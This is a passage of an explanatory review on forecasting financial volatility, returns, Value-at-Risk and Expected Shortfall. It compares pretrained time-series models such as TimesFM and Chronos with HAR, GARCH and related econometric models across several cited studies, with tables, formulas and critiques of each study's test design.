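Even matching Log-HAR is a good result for a network that has never trained on the series, because models that were trained on it did worse. Brini fitted boosted trees and two kinds of neural network to the latest 1,000 days of each asset. Their one-day ratios were 1.171 for the trees, 1.142 for a feedforward network and 1.047 for an LSTM, and all three were at least 19% worse than Log-HAR at five and 22 days. Part of the gap at longer horizons comes from forecasting those days directly instead of step by step. Tiny Time Mixers is also a small neural network, so its better result suggests that the benefit comes from training on many series rather than from the flexibility of networks. The theory of pooling predicts this benefit when one series is too short for a complex model.

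Further training on volatility data added little, and neither Tiny Time Mixers nor Sundial improved consistently. Brini fine-tuned both on data from the 3,000 largest US stocks of each year through the end of 2020, and tested them on data from 2022 onward. Retraining all of Tiny Time Mixers' weights made its one-day forecasts worse, from 0.983 to 0.999, and its 22-day forecasts better, from 0.989 to 0.972.

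In research at the Federal Reserve Board, Kilic (2026) also found little benefit from machine learning on a single volatility series. In *Linear and nonlinear econometric models against machine learning models*, Kilic tested boosted trees and four neural networks, none of them pretrained, on the S&P 500 from 2006 to 2025. The table gives squared forecast errors for models that Kilic re-estimated once a year on all earlier data.

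| Model | 1 day | 5 days | 22 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAR | 0.093 | 0.167 | 0.246 |
| Feedforward network | 0.093 | 0.164 | 0.261 |
| LSTM | 0.103 | 0.178 | 0.270 |
| Boosted trees | 0.102 | 0.183 | 0.276 |
| HAR with regime switching | 0.051 | 0.084 | 0.155 |
| ARFIMA | 0.104 | 0.104 | 0.104 |

The feedforward network is about as accurate as HAR one and five days ahead, and less accurate 22 days ahead. Adding predictors such as interest rates, news sentiment and the VIX index of expected volatility doesn't change the broad ranking. Kilic reports similar results for the database of 40 stocks that Brini uses.

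Kilic's main conclusion is that specialised econometric models forecast much better than HAR or machine learning. A regime-switching model is best at the one-day horizon and ARFIMA is best at the 22-day horizon. The regime-switching model has different coefficients for calm and turbulent markets and estimates from the data which state the market is in.

These wins are much less certain than the results comparing HAR with machine learning. ARFIMA's error is the same at 22 days as at one, which isn't plausible for a genuine forecast. In Brini's stock data, its squared error doubles between those horizons. Kilic's ARFIMA forecasts most likely used values recorded between the forecast date and the target date. The 45% gain from regime switching at one day also needs confirmation, because no model in Brini's study has a squared error more than 3% below HAR's at that horizon.

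### What better forecasts are worth to an investor

Brini also estimates what the forecasts are worth to an investor who wants a steady volatility of 20% a year. The investor holds less of an asset when its forecast volatility is high. If the forecast is 1% a day, or about 15.9% a year, the investor puts 126% of their wealth in the asset, borrowing the extra 26%. If the forecast doubles to 2% a day, the position falls to 63%.

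Before trading costs, perfect forecasts would be worth 4% of wealth a year to this investor, and Log-HAR's forecasts are worth 3.54%. Tiny Time Mixers' forecasts are worth 0.021 percentage points more than Log-HAR's, or $210 a year on a $1 million portfolio. Perfect forecasts would be worth about $4,550 a year more than Log-HAR's on the same portfolio.

With trading costs, the gain from Tiny Time Mixers rises to 0.21 points, or about $2,100 a year. Most of this comes from steadier day-to-day forecasts rather than greater accuracy, because the investor trades about 24 times total wealth each year instead of 29. The small version of Chronos-Bolt gains slightly more, at 0.225 points, although it is less accurate than Log-HAR. If the investor moved only 15% of the way to the target position each day, which would itself reduce trading, the gain from Tiny Time Mixers would be about 0.07 points.

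### Why averaging the two kinds of model helps

The simple average of the Tiny Time Mixers and Log-HAR forecasts has ratios of 0.978, 0.986 and 0.982 at the three horizons, slightly better than either model alone. At the one-day horizon, the average is significantly more accurate than Log-HAR on 35 of the 50 assets.

This is surprising at first, because the two models' errors are almost the same, with a median correlation of 0.973 at one day. But averaging can help even then if the models are about equally accurate. Let the better model's typical error be 1, the other's $k$, and their correlation $\rho$. The average forecast has a squared error of $(1+k^2+2\rho k)/4$, which is below 1 when

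$$\rho<\frac{3-k^2}{2k}.$$

At one day, the median $k$ is 1.008, so the limit is 0.984. The correlation is below the limit for 37 of the 50 assets at one day, but for only seven at 22 days.

QLIKE has a similar rule. Suppose one model forecasts a variance of 2 and the other 4, so that their harmonic mean is $2/(1/2+1/4)=2.67$. If the realized variance is 3, the separate forecasts have losses of 0.094 and 0.038, an average of 0.066, while the harmonic mean has a loss of 0.007. The gain of 0.059 would be the same for any realized variance, because it depends only on how far apart the two forecasts are. The combination beats both models when this gain, averaged over time, is more than half the difference between their average losses. Brini attributes about 90% of the simple average's gain over its two members to this effect. Both models forecast too little variance, so the gain doesn't come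 from opposite biases cancelling.

Averaging also avoids having to choose between the two models. The more accurate model changes from one half-year to the next about seven times per asset, so recent accuracy is a poor guide to which will do better next. Weights estimated from past errors did not consistently improve on equal weights.

Hyndman's objection to uncombined baselines applies here too. The average of the Log-HAR forecast and the forecast from the HAR model with jumps has ratios of 0.984 at one day and 0.991 at five, almost the same as Tiny Time Mixers alone. The average's gain and most of Tiny Time Mixers' lead at those horizons come from a better forecast level. At 22 days, Tiny Time Mixers is still ahead, with a ratio of 0.988 against 1.006 for the average.

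### TimesFM, HAR and Realized GARCH on 21 stock indices

Neither Brini nor Kilic tests a GARCH model. In *Foundation Time-Series AI Model for Realized Volatility Forecasting*, Goel, Pasricha and colleagues (2025) test Realized GARCH, which extends GARCH by using realized variance as well as daily returns. They forecast the realized variance of 21 stock indices one day ahead, with data from 2000 to 2021. They use TimesFM 2.0 both zero-shot and fine-tuned in three rounds as the data move forward in time, and they re-estimate the econometric models on the same schedule. The table gives average errors relative to HAR's.

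| Model | Squared error | QLIKE |
|---|---|---|
| HAR | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| HAR on logarithms | 1.09 | 1.02 |
| Realized GARCH | 6.81 | 2.65 |
| TimesFM, zero-shot, 512 days of context | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| TimesFM, fine-tuned, 512 days | 1.05 | 0.97 |
| TimesFM, fine-tuned on logarithms, 64 days | 0.97 | 1.04 |

Only one version of TimesFM beats HAR on squared error, and it is fine-tuned. On QLIKE, the best model is zero-shot TimesFM with the longest context. Goel and colleagues' conclusion that fine-tuning is essential therefore holds only for squared error. No version beats HAR on both scores, and the gains are 3% or 4%. The HAR baseline is also weaker than Brini's, because Goel and colleagues fitted it to variance and re-estimated it only three times.

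The poor result for Realized GARCH is weak evidence about GARCH models in general. Its average percentage error was 342%, compared with 91% for HAR. A forecast that is too low cannot be off by more than 100%, so many of its forecasts must have been several times too high. This may be because Realized GARCH forecasts the variance of daily returns, which normally include overnight price changes, whereas the realized variance in this study covers only trading hours.

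Brini left out Realized GARCH because of this difference. It would need daily returns as an additional input and a further equation to turn its output into a forecast of realized volatility, so it would no longer be using the same information as the other models. The nearest substitute in the study is the multiplicative error model,

$$\mu_t=\omega+\alpha\sigma_{t-1}+\beta\mu_{t-1},$$

which has the form of GARCH(1,1) with realized volatility in place of the squared return. It was 1.6% worse than Log-HAR at one day and 13% worse at 22, ahead of most of the pretrained models at both horizons. The GARCH recursion is therefore competitive when it has good data. An ordinary GARCH model, with only one return a day, would probably do worse on this task, but so would a pretrained model limited to the same returns.

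## Daily returns and Value-at-Risk, where GARCH is the standard

GARCH needs only one return a day, which is often all that an investor has. A forecaster can use those returns to try to predict the direction of tomorrow's price move or how much the price may move. The direction is nearly unpredictable. Suppose a share gains 8% a year and typically moves by 1.4% a day, as in the GARCH example at the start. Its average daily gain is about 0.03%, so if its returns are normally distributed, a forecaster who predicts a rise every day is right 51% of the time.

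Past prices help little in forecasting daily returns, because traders act on what they expect. If they expected a 2% rise tomorrow, they would buy today, and the price would rise today instead. Traders who expect a turbulent day still don't know which way the price will go, so their trading doesn't remove the pattern in the size of the swings. Brini describes daily returns as close to white noise, while volatility persists for weeks.

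### Forecasting returns

The sixth M competition tested forecasts of relative returns. It ran live for a year from March 2022, before any of the current pretrained models existed. Teams forecast how 50 US stocks and 50 exchange-traded funds would rank by return over the next four weeks, giving the probability that each asset would finish in the top fifth, the second fifth and so on (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023, *The M6 forecasting competition*). The naive benchmark gave each fifth a probability of 20%.

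Only 38 of 163 teams beat that benchmark. In a parallel contest on investment decisions, 47 teams beat the benchmark portfolio, and 11 teams beat both benchmarks. If success in the two contests were unrelated, we would also expect 11.

Rahimikia, Ni and Wang (2025), in *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance*, tested pretrained models on daily stock returns in excess of the risk-free rate. Their data cover 94 countries and regions from 1990 to 2023. The main test uses about 10,000 US stocks from 2001 to 2023, with a forecast for the next day only. They measure accuracy against a forecast of zero:

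$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum (r-\hat r)^2}{\sum r^2}.$$

A negative value means the model's forecasts have larger squared errors than forecasting zero every day. They also form a portfolio each day by buying the tenth of stocks with the highest forecasts and selling short the tenth with the lowest. The portfolio's Sharpe ratio is its average return divided by the standard deviation of its returns, on a yearly scale.

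The table compares CatBoost, a program for boosted trees, with Chronos and TimesFM 2.0. Every model receives 512 days of past returns, except in the first column of results.

| Model | R², 21 days of input | R² | Direction correct | Sharpe ratio before costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | −0.04% | −0.03% | 51.2% | 6.39 |
| Chronos, zero-shot | −23.8% | −1.4% | 51.0% | 2.92 |
| Chronos, fine-tuned | −2.3% | −1.9% | 50.3% | −0.32 |
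| Chronos, trained only on US returns | −1.4% | −0.6% | 51.4% | 5.42 |
| TimesFM, zero-shot | −11.8% | −2.8% | 49.8% | −0.18 |
| TimesFM, fine-tuned | −562% | −147% | 50.0% | −0.73 |
| TimesFM, trained only on US returns | −16.3% | −14.8% | 51.1% | 3.61 |

None of these models beats a forecast of zero on squared error. With short inputs, zero-shot Chronos ranks the stocks in the wrong order. Its Sharpe ratio with 21 days of input is −2.52, probably because it extends recent movements while daily returns tend to reverse.

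Training the same networks from scratch on returns worked much better than fine-tuning the public versions. A small TimesFM network reached a Sharpe ratio of 7.62, above CatBoost's, when its training data was expanded with foreign returns and company characteristics. Adding synthetic series instead helped about as much, so the extra series don't have to be financial.

Poor point forecasts can still rank stocks well. Zero-shot Toto had an R² of −111%, but a portfolio based on its forecasts had a Sharpe ratio of 6.10. If every forecast were ten times the actual return, the squared errors would be very large, but the forecasts would still rank the stocks correctly.

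Investors could not earn these returns in practice. Weighting the stocks by market value cuts CatBoost's Sharpe ratio from 6.39 to 0.32, so most of its profit comes from small companies. With the same weighting, the Chronos network trained on returns has a Sharpe ratio of 1.04. Every strategy in Rahimikia and colleagues' cost comparison loses money when trading costs are 0.4%.

The study includes neither ARIMA nor GARCH. Its closest model to ARIMA is a linear regression on past returns, pooled across stocks. The regression forecasts the direction correctly more than 51.8% of the time, which is better than any model in the table, but its R² is worse than CatBoost's.

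In *Kronos*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2025) also trained a model on financial data alone, using 12 billion records of prices and trading volumes from 45 exchanges. They report that its price forecasts have a rank correlation with outcomes 93% higher than the leading general pretrained model's. But such correlations are very low to begin with, between 0.01 and 0.04 for two simpler networks in the same paper.

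### From GARCH to Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall

Banks care more about how much they could lose tomorrow than about the most likely return. The 1% Value-at-Risk, or VaR, is the loss that should be exceeded on only one day in 100. Expected Shortfall, or ES, is the average loss on the days when the loss exceeds VaR. Two portfolios can both have a VaR of 4% while one has an ES of 5% and the other has an ES of 20%.

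A GARCH model gives the standard deviation $\sigma_t$ of tomorrow's return. With an expected return $\mu_t$ and an assumed distribution for the errors, scaled to have a variance of 1,

$$\text{VaR}_t=-(\mu_t+\sigma_t a_\alpha),\qquad \text{ES}_t=-(\mu_t+\sigma_t m_\alpha).$$

Here $a_\alpha$ is the value that a fraction $\alpha$ of errors fall below, and $m_\alpha$ is the average of those errors. For a normal distribution, $a_{0.01}$ is −2.33. Extreme returns are more common than a normal distribution implies, so analysts often use a Student-t distribution, which has fatter tails. With five degrees of freedom, its $a_{0.01}$ is −2.61.

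In the GARCH example at the start, the variance was 1.8 after a day without surprises and 3.4 after an unexpected fall of 4%. With an expected return of zero, the forecasts are:

| Previous day | Errors | VaR, 1% | ES, 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No surprise | Normal | 3.12% | 3.14% |
| No surprise | Student-t | 3.50% | 3.66% |
| Fall of 4% | Normal | 4.29% | 4.31% |
| Fall of 4% | Student-t | 4.81% | 5.03% |

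One bad day raises VaR by 37%. Replacing the normal distribution with the Student-t adds another 12%, although the variance is the same.

*E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models* (2026) describes expected shortfall (ES) as the main measure of extreme losses for banks that use their own models under the international Basel rules. It also calls GARCH with an autoregressive mean one of the most popular models for financial data. ES is harder to test than VaR because quantile loss is lowest on average for the correct VaR forecast, but no score has this property for ES alone. Researchers therefore have to score ES and VaR together or use an indirect test.

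### Counting the breaches

A breach is a day on which the loss exceeds VaR. The Kupiec test checks whether the number of breaches $N$ in $T$ days is consistent with the intended rate $\alpha$:

$$LR=2\left[N\log\frac{N}{\alpha T}+(T-N)\log\frac{1-N/T}{1-\alpha}\right].$$

The first term is zero when there are no breaches. The test rejects the model at the 5% level if $LR$ exceeds 3.84. A year has about 250 trading days, so a correct 1% VaR should have 2.5 breaches on average.

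| Breaches in 250 days | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LR | 5.03 | 1.18 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.77 | 1.96 | 3.56 | 5.50 |

A model passes if it has between one and six breaches, and fails for being too cautious if it has none. The test is weak with only a year of data. If breaches are independent, a model with a true breach rate of 2%, twice the target, passes 76% of the time.

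Regulators use a simpler rule that puts a model in the green zone if it has up to four breaches in 250 days, the yellow zone if it has five to nine, and the red zone if it has ten or more. A perfectly calibrated model is in the green zone 89% of the time, and the model with twice the correct breach rate is there 44% of the time.

Neither rule depends on when the breaches happen. Three breaches pass both rules even if they all fall in one week of a crash, when the model has plainly failed to react. The Christoffersen test therefore also checks whether a breach makes another more likely the next day. The simplest VaR forecast, a quantile of past returns, can have about the right number of breaches over many years but adapts slowly when volatility rises.

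### Why nine quantiles are not enough

TimesFM-3, Chronos-Bolt and several other pretrained models forecast only nine quantiles. The lowest is the 10th percentile, so the forecast doesn't show how far below that level the return may fall.

A forecaster can fit a distribution to the nine quantiles and use its 1% quantile as the VaR, but the result depends on which distribution they choose. Suppose the 10th percentile is a loss of 1.28%. A normal distribution and a Student-t with five degrees of freedom can both match it, and their other eight quantiles differ by less than 0.05 percentage points, yet their 1% VaRs are 2.33% and 2.92%. A tiny error in the model's quantiles or a different choice of distribution can therefore change VaR by a quarter. The forecaster can instead use a model that forecasts the 1% quantile directly. Chronos-2 does this as released, while TimesFM needs fine-tuning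 first.

### TimesFM and GARCH on 91 large companies

In *Time-Series Foundation AI Model for Value-at-Risk Forecasting*, Goel, Pasricha and Kanniainen (2024) fine-tuned the first version of TimesFM in this way. They used daily returns on a global index of 100 large companies and on 91 of those companies. They estimated or fine-tuned the models on data from 2005 to 2014, then forecast VaR for 2,268 days up to September 2023.

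The comparison includes GARCH with three error distributions: normal, skewed Student-t and the distribution of the model's own past errors. A fourth econometric model, GAS, updates VaR itself after each return, without first forecasting the variance. The simplest method takes a quantile of the last 512 returns.

Each model's deviation is how far its ratio of actual to expected breaches is from 1. The table shows how much larger this deviation was, on average, for the other models than for TimesFM fine-tuned to forecast one day ahead.

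| Method | 1% VaR | 2.5% VaR | 5% VaR | 10% VaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GARCH, normal | 0.564 | 0.152 | 0.069 | 0.121 |
| GARCH, skewed Student-t | 0.072 | 0.111 | 0.113 | 0.078 |
| GARCH, past errors | 0.103 | 0.079 | 0.078 | 0.051 |
| GAS | 0.096 | 0.028 | 0.014 | 0.016 |
| Quantile of past returns | 0.020 | 0.057 | 0.045 | 0.021 |

Fine-tuned TimesFM is closest to the right number of breaches at every level, but its leads over GAS at 2.5% and 5%, and over past returns at 1%, could be due to chance. Its leads at 1% are also small in practice. With 22.7 breaches expected, a difference of 0.072 is less than two breaches per share in almost nine years. The exception is GARCH with normal errors, which is off by a further 13 breaches. TimesFM and GAS are about equally good on quantile loss, which also depends on the timing and size of losses.

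Without fine-tuning, TimesFM could forecast only the 10% VaR. Forecasting one day at a time, it was about as accurate as GARCH with normal errors. Forecasting 21 days at a time, it was slightly more accurate than all three GARCH models but less accurate than GAS and the quantile of past returns.

The test design favours TimesFM. Goel, Pasricha and Kanniainen estimated the GARCH coefficients once, on data that included the 2008 crash, and kept them for the whole test, although banks can re-estimate them every day. They also fitted each GARCH model to a single share, but fine-tuned TimesFM on the returns of all the companies. Some of TimesFM's lead may therefore come from pooling data across companies, which a GARCH model with shared coefficients could also do.

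### Three newer models in five European markets

*Can Foundation Models Manage Risk?* (Jheng, Tak and colleagues, 2026) tested Chronos-2, TimesFM-2.5 and Moirai 2 without fine-tuning. The models forecast one-day VaR from 2018 to 2025 for the main stock index and a currency pair in each of Romania, Poland, Czechia, Hungary and Bulgaria. For Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5, the paper fitted a Student-t distribution to nine quantiles, from the 10th to the 90th percentile, and did not use Chronos-2's own 1% quantile. The results for these two models therefore also depend on the Student-t assumption.

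The main benchmark is GJR-GARCH, which adds a term to the GARCH variance equation that applies only after a fall:

$$\sigma_t^2=\omega+\alpha u_{t-1}^2+\gamma u_{t-1}^2\,\mathbf 1(u_{t-1}<0)+\beta\sigma_{t-1}^2 .$$

With a positive $\gamma$, a fall raises the variance more than an equally large rise, as often happens in stock markets.

Jheng and colleagues also adjusted each pretrained model's VaR for its recent errors. They took the difference between the return and the VaR threshold on each of the last 250 days, then shifted the next threshold by the 1% quantile of those differences. If the model had the right number of breaches over those days, the shift is close to zero.

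They report that Chronos-2 was in the green zone 90% of the time, the same as GJR-GARCH, and that the adjustment raised this to 96.7%. Their breach rates are more mixed. The table averages the 1% VaR breach rates over the five stock indices and the five currency pairs.

| Method | Stock indices | Currencies |
|---|---|---|
| GJR-GARCH | 1.67% | 1.45% |
| Quantile of past returns | 1.76% | 1.42% |
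| Chronos-2 | 1.40% | 0.77% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 1.61% | 1.26% |
| Moirai 2 | 1.44% | 1.61% |
| Chronos-2, adjusted | 1.35% | 1.80% |
| TimesFM-2.5, adjusted | 1.68% | 1.62% |
| Moirai 2, adjusted | 1.45% | 1.43% |

Almost every method underestimates risk. With about 2,000 days per series, a method passes the Kupiec test if its breach rate is between 0.6% and about 1.45%. GJR-GARCH passes on two of the ten series, while TimesFM-2.5 and Moirai 2 each pass on seven. Moirai 2 fails badly on the Romanian leu, with a breach rate of 4%.

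The result for Chronos-2 rests on much less data. Its breach rates are all multiples of about 1/400 before the adjustment and about 1/150 after it, so Jheng and colleagues seem to have tested the original version on only about 400 days per series and the adjusted version on about 150. A correct model would have only one or two breaches in 150 days, so the 96.7% is weak evidence that the adjustment helps. For the other two models, the adjustment made breach rates more alike across markets, but it moved them closer to 1% on average only for Moirai 2.

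GJR-GARCH was also at a disadvantage because Jheng and colleagues fitted it to only 250 daily returns at a time, which is about one year of trading and a quarter of the history Brini used for the econometric models. A GARCH model needs many turbulent and calm periods to estimate how fast shocks fade, and one year may not contain enough of them.

GJR-GARCH does better on average than the three pretrained models in the expected shortfall (ES) test, mostly because each pretrained model does badly on one series. The test statistic is zero when total losses on breach days match the forecasts, and −0.44 when they are 44% larger than forecast. It averages −0.44 for GJR-GARCH, −0.71 for Chronos-2, −0.84 for TimesFM-2.5 and −1.18 for Moirai 2. Without each method's worst series, the averages are −0.41 for GJR-GARCH, about zero for Chronos-2, and −0.27 for both TimesFM-2.5 and Moirai 2.

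Errors in the currency data may explain some of those extreme values. The dollar falls by about 34% against the Bulgarian lev on one day in the sample and rises by about 50% on another, although Bulgaria tied the lev to the euro. A single wrong price would produce such a pair of moves.

### GARCH against models trained on financial data

Although Kronos was trained on billions of financial records, it did not beat GARCH at forecasting realized volatility in every market. Shi and colleagues found it more accurate than ARCH and GARCH in Shanghai but less accurate than GARCH on the Nasdaq. In Japan, neither Kronos nor GARCH was consistently better.

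Neural networks without pretraining can also match GARCH on VaR. *Market risk estimation using GARCH models, AI and Hybrid Metamodels* (Donoiu and Anghel, 2026) compared methods on 30 stock indices and large companies from 2001 to 2024. The figures in the table are for 5% VaR, and the last three columns show the share of assets on which each method passed.

| Method | Breach rate | Kupiec | Christoffersen | ES test |
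|---|---|---|---|---|
| GARCH | 3.9% | 90% | 87% | 53% |
| Recurrent network | 5.3% | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| GARCH, with limited use of AI forecasts | 5.0% | 97% | 97% | 83% |
| Random forest for quantiles | 12.7% | 10% | 7% | 3% |
| Boosted trees for quantiles | 14.9% | 0% | 0% | 3% |

GARCH overestimated VaR here but underestimated it in the European test. The assumed error distribution could explain part of the difference. If returns follow a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom, a model with normal errors sets the 5% VaR too high, at 1.64 standard deviations instead of 1.56, and the 1% VaR too low, at 2.33 instead of 2.61.

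The most balanced method in the table, from Donoiu and Anghel, starts from an average of GARCH models and brings in machine learning forecasts only when there is evidence that they help, such as during high volatility. The recurrent network had the best breach counts, but its breaches clustered more often.

### Adding a GARCH model to a pretrained forecast

A pretrained model can forecast the centre of a series while GARCH adjusts the width of the interval around it. *Improving Conditional Coverage in Time-Series Foundation Models via Direct Volatility Modeling*, a workshop abstract from the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, reports that pretrained models' intervals contain too few outcomes in volatile periods, even when they contain about the right number overall. The abstract also reports that a GARCH model of the forecast errors corrects much of this shortfall.

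*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that five pretrained models were better calibrated than the baselines and generally neither too confident nor too cautious. A model can appear well calibrated overall even if its intervals are too narrow in turbulent periods, because intervals that are too wide in calm periods can offset them.

Cho and Matteson (2026), in *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals*, set out the method in full. They first convert a model's nine quantiles into one standard deviation $\hat\sigma_t$. They then divide each past forecast error by the standard deviation that the model gave for that day, and fit a GARCH-type model to these scaled errors:

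$$e_t=\frac{y_t-\hat y_t}{\hat\sigma_t},\qquad s_t^2=\omega+a\,e_{t-1}^2+b\,s_{t-1}^2 .$$

The factor $s_t$ scales the width of the next interval. Suppose a model forecasts 5,000 bicycle rentals with normal errors and a standard deviation of 800, so its 80% interval is 5,000 ± 1,025. Yesterday's error was twice the standard deviation, and yesterday's $s^2$ was 1. With $\omega=0.05$, $a=0.2$ and $b=0.75$, today's $s^2$ is $0.05+0.2\times4+0.75\times1=1.6$. Its square root is about 1.265, so the interval widens to about 5,000 ± 1,297.

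They applied this to Chronos-2, Moirai 2 and TimesFM-2.5 on four series, none of them financial. For every run of 100 forecasts, they calculated how far the share of outcomes inside the 80% interval was from 80%. The table gives the typical deviation in percentage points, averaged over the three models.

| Series | 1–4 steps, original | With GARCH | 9–16 steps, original | With GARCH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
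| Bicycle rentals, Washington | 7.8 | 4.9 | 8.9 | 8.1 |
| Flow of the Colorado River | 10.1 | 6.1 | 17.3 | 11.2 |
| Electricity demand, New York | 8.8 | 5.2 | 12.3 | 7.4 |
| Nitrogen dioxide, Pasadena | 8.1 | 6.4 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

Even with perfect intervals, coverage would typically differ from its target by 4 percentage points in runs of 100 independent outcomes. The GARCH correction therefore removes most of the avoidable error on three of the series at one to four steps ahead. It helps less at longer horizons because a GARCH forecast returns to its long-run level.

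The correction can narrow intervals as well as widen them. On the Colorado River at one to four steps ahead, it made TimesFM-2.5's typical interval 13% narrower, and the intervals still contained 81% of outcomes. Several conformal methods, which adjust intervals using past misses or errors, usually made the deviations larger than in the original forecasts. Some of these methods respond only to whether an outcome fell outside the interval, while GARCH also responds to how far outside it fell.

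Cho and Matteson don't include an ordinary ARIMA model with GARCH errors, so their results don't show that the pretrained part is necessary. That part would contribute less on daily returns, because the best forecast of the centre is close to zero. It could still help if its estimate of the spread contained information that past shocks don't. VaR would also be a harder test than an 80% interval, because the correction already helped less with 95% intervals at the longer horizons.
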